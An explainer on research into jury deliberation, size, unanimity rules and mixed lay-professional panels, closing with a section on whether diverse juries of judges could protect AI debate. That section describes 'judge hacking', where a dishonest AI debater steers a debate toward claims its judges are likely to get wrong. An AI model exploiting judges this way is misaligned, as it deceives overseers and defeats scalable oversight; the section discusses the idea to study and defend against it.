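When at least eight of twelve jurors favoured conviction on the first vote, the jury convicted 89% of the time. When at least eight favoured acquittal, the jury acquitted 87% of the time. Yet 62% of jurors reported changing their mind at least once during the case, and 24% did so while talking to the other jurors. Another 20% only began to lean towards a side during those discussions. Of the juries that began almost evenly split, 80% reached a verdict after discussion.

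A jury may discuss the case for some time before its first vote, so that vote is an imperfect measure of what jurors thought before they talked. The figures could therefore underestimate the effect of discussion.

Jurors can agree on a verdict without all being convinced by it. Waters and Hans asked jurors what verdict they would have given as a "one-person jury". In 38% of trials, at least one juror said they would have given a different verdict from the jury's. Some of these jurors may have been reporting their opinion from before the discussion, but others had probably given in to the majority.

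Mock-jury experiments have suggested that jurors who favour acquittal find it easier to win over a majority than those who favour conviction. Waters and Hans found no such difference in real trials. Their data can't show whether jurors who changed their minds switched to the correct verdict, because nobody knew what the correct verdicts were.

A larger jury has more to discuss. If each juror has a 30% chance of noticing an important detail, at least one of twelve will notice it 99% of the time, compared with 88% for a jury of six. A larger jury is also more likely to include people from minority groups. If one person in ten belongs to a particular minority, a random jury of twelve has a 72% chance of including at least one member, compared with 47% for a jury of six.

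The United States has allowed juries of six since 1970, so researchers have been able to compare them with juries of twelve. In a 1997 analysis of 17 studies, Michael Saks and Mollie Marti found that juries of twelve were more likely to include minority members, deliberated for longer and failed to reach a verdict more often. They may also have remembered testimony more accurately. These findings don't directly measure whether their verdicts were better, although better recall should help. Under Condorcet's formula, if each juror is right 60% of the time and a coin toss settles ties, a jury of twelve would be right 75% of the time and a jury of six 68%. But the formula describes a majority vote, and most criminal juries need far more than a bare majority to convict.

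### Does unanimity protect the innocent?

In 1998, the political scientists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that requiring every juror to agree can make a jury more likely to convict an innocent person, even though the rule seems the safest way to prevent that.

In the model, each juror sees a private clue about whether the defendant is guilty, and the clue is right more often than not. If conviction requires a unanimous vote, one juror's vote affects the outcome only when all the others vote to convict. A juror whose clue points to innocence should therefore assume that they do. If each clue is right 80% of the time and the other eleven jurors vote according to their clues, then eleven clues point to guilt and one to innocence. The odds of guilt are more than a million to one, so the juror should vote to convict.

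But the other jurors can reason in the same way, which makes their votes less informative. In the model's equilibrium, a juror with a clue pointing to innocence is indifferent between the two votes and votes to convict some of the time. The table gives the results for twelve jurors whose clues are right 80% of the time, who start with even odds of guilt, and who want to convict only when guilt is at least 90% likely. Under unanimity, those whose clues point to innocence vote to convict 58% of the time.

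| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants not convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, everyone votes honestly | Almost none | 93% |
| Unanimity, jurors reason about the others' votes | 0.7% | 65% |
| Seven votes to convict | 0.4% | 2% |

When conviction takes seven votes, jurors have no reason to vote against their own clue. Requiring unanimity leads to more wrongful convictions and more wrongful acquittals than requiring seven votes. Enlarging the jury doesn't help, because the rate of wrongful convictions under unanimity approaches 0.8% instead of zero.

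The model's jurors never speak to each other. If they could share their clues, they wouldn't need to guess what the others know. The model also treats a jury that can't agree as an acquittal, when in reality there may be a second trial.

Experiments support the reasoning about individual jurors more than the conclusion about juries. In 2000, Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested groups of three and six people, using coloured balls as clues. Under unanimity, many people voted to "convict" against their own clue. But groups of six still convicted fewer innocents under unanimity than under majority rule. Not everyone votes strategically, and under unanimity one person who follows their own clue and votes to acquit can block a conviction.

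In a 2011 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv, the voting rule clearly affected group decisions when people couldn't talk. When they could, they mostly shared what they knew, decided better, and reached similar results under each rule. Unlike these groups, real jurors disagree about what the evidence means, and they can't settle that by sharing a simple fact such as the colour of a ball. Still, the experiments give little reason to think that requiring unanimity makes a deliberating jury more likely to convict innocent people.

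### Lay people and professionals on one panel

A panel of professional judges and lay people could combine the advantages of both. Japan has used such panels to try certain serious crimes since 2009, each with three professionals and six lay members. A conviction needs the vote of at least one professional, but the lay members can acquit on their own. They can also question the defendant and help decide the sentence.

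Lay members may simply follow the professionals, leaving a panel of nine with at most three independent opinions. How much this matters depends on how much more accurate the professionals are. The table assumes that lay members are right 60% of the time, that everyone's errors are independent unless they copy someone, and that a simple majority decides.

| Each professional is right | All nine vote independently | Lay members copy the professional majority |
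|---|---|---|
| 65% of the time | 77% | 72% |
| 75% of the time | 83% | 84% |

Deferring to the professionals wastes the lay members' judgement if the professionals are only slightly better, but does no harm if they are much better. In the second case, giving the professionals' votes more weight would be better still, at 86%. Spencer estimates that professional judges are only two to five points more accurate than whole juries, but the estimates don't cover the accuracy of a single juror, so we can't use them to tell which row is closer to reality.

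In Japan, it is hard to find out how often lay members defer to professional judges, because lay members face criminal penalties for revealing what the panel discussed. Even when they don't defer, lay and professional members may make some of the same mistakes. *Man and machine* (2026) lists experiments that found confirmation bias, hindsight bias and the influence of an irrelevant starting number in both jurors and professional judges.

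### Could diverse juries protect AI debate?

Debate judges have predictable weaknesses too, and debaters have a strong incentive to find them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute, treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (June 2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata called exploiting such errors "judge hacking" and proposed diverse juries as a possible defence.

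Recursive debates narrow a dispute to one small claim, as in the example about counting primes. A dishonest debater can steer the debate towards a claim that the judge is likely to get wrong, so a judge who is right 95% of the time on average may get far more than 5% of debates wrong.

Suppose a judge has a blind spot covering 5% of the claims that a debater could steer towards. A majority of three judges, each with an unrelated 5% blind spot, would be wrong on 0.7% of claims. With eleven such judges, the majority would be wrong on roughly six in a million. This is a strong argument for a diverse jury, because eleven copies of the first judge would still be wrong on 5% of them.

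By the same calculation, if 1% of claims fool everyone, no number of judges will bring the error rate below 1%, and a debater who can search through thousands of claims will find one that does. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues similarly predict that majority voting will preserve an error that most of a jury shares. A jury therefore needs judges who make different mistakes, which different backgrounds or developers don't guarantee. Yang and colleagues' mixed juries show how easily a varied panel can make the same mistakes.

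Some evidence suggests that models can differ enough for a jury of them to help. Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant that partly learned what persuaded one particular judge, so an argument that exploits one model may fail on another. However, training a debater against both models would favor arguments that work on both.

Carro and colleagues' experiment with panels of seven models is the most direct test so far. It recorded how often judges who were in the minority after a debate changed their answers during discussion. When all seven judges were the same model, 16.5% of minority judges with the right answer gave it up, while only 8.6% of those with the wrong answer corrected it. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion moved minority judges towards the truth. But the researchers didn't test mixed panels that vote without discussion, which is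 the simplest version of the proposal. The debaters also argued for assigned statements and couldn't search for a panel's weaknesses, so the experiment measured ordinary accuracy rather than resistance to judge hacking.

Human juries might benefit from members who can spot manipulation. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, 30% of the people who read a debate with a rhetorical trick correctly identified the side using it. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges. Some of them probably guessed, but if each juror had a 30% chance of spotting the trick, a random jury of twelve would almost always include at least one person who spotted it. That juror could warn the others only if the jury talked before voting, and would then have to persuade them. In real trials, a large majority on the first vote usually wins.

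Whether a mixed jury works will depend on how well it judges debaters that are trying to fool it. Researchers could test this by training debaters against the jury and checking its verdicts on questions with known answers, looking for claims that fool most of the members at once. Measuring beforehand how often the judges make the same mistakes would take less work, but it could miss shared weaknesses that appear only when debaters are trained against the jury.
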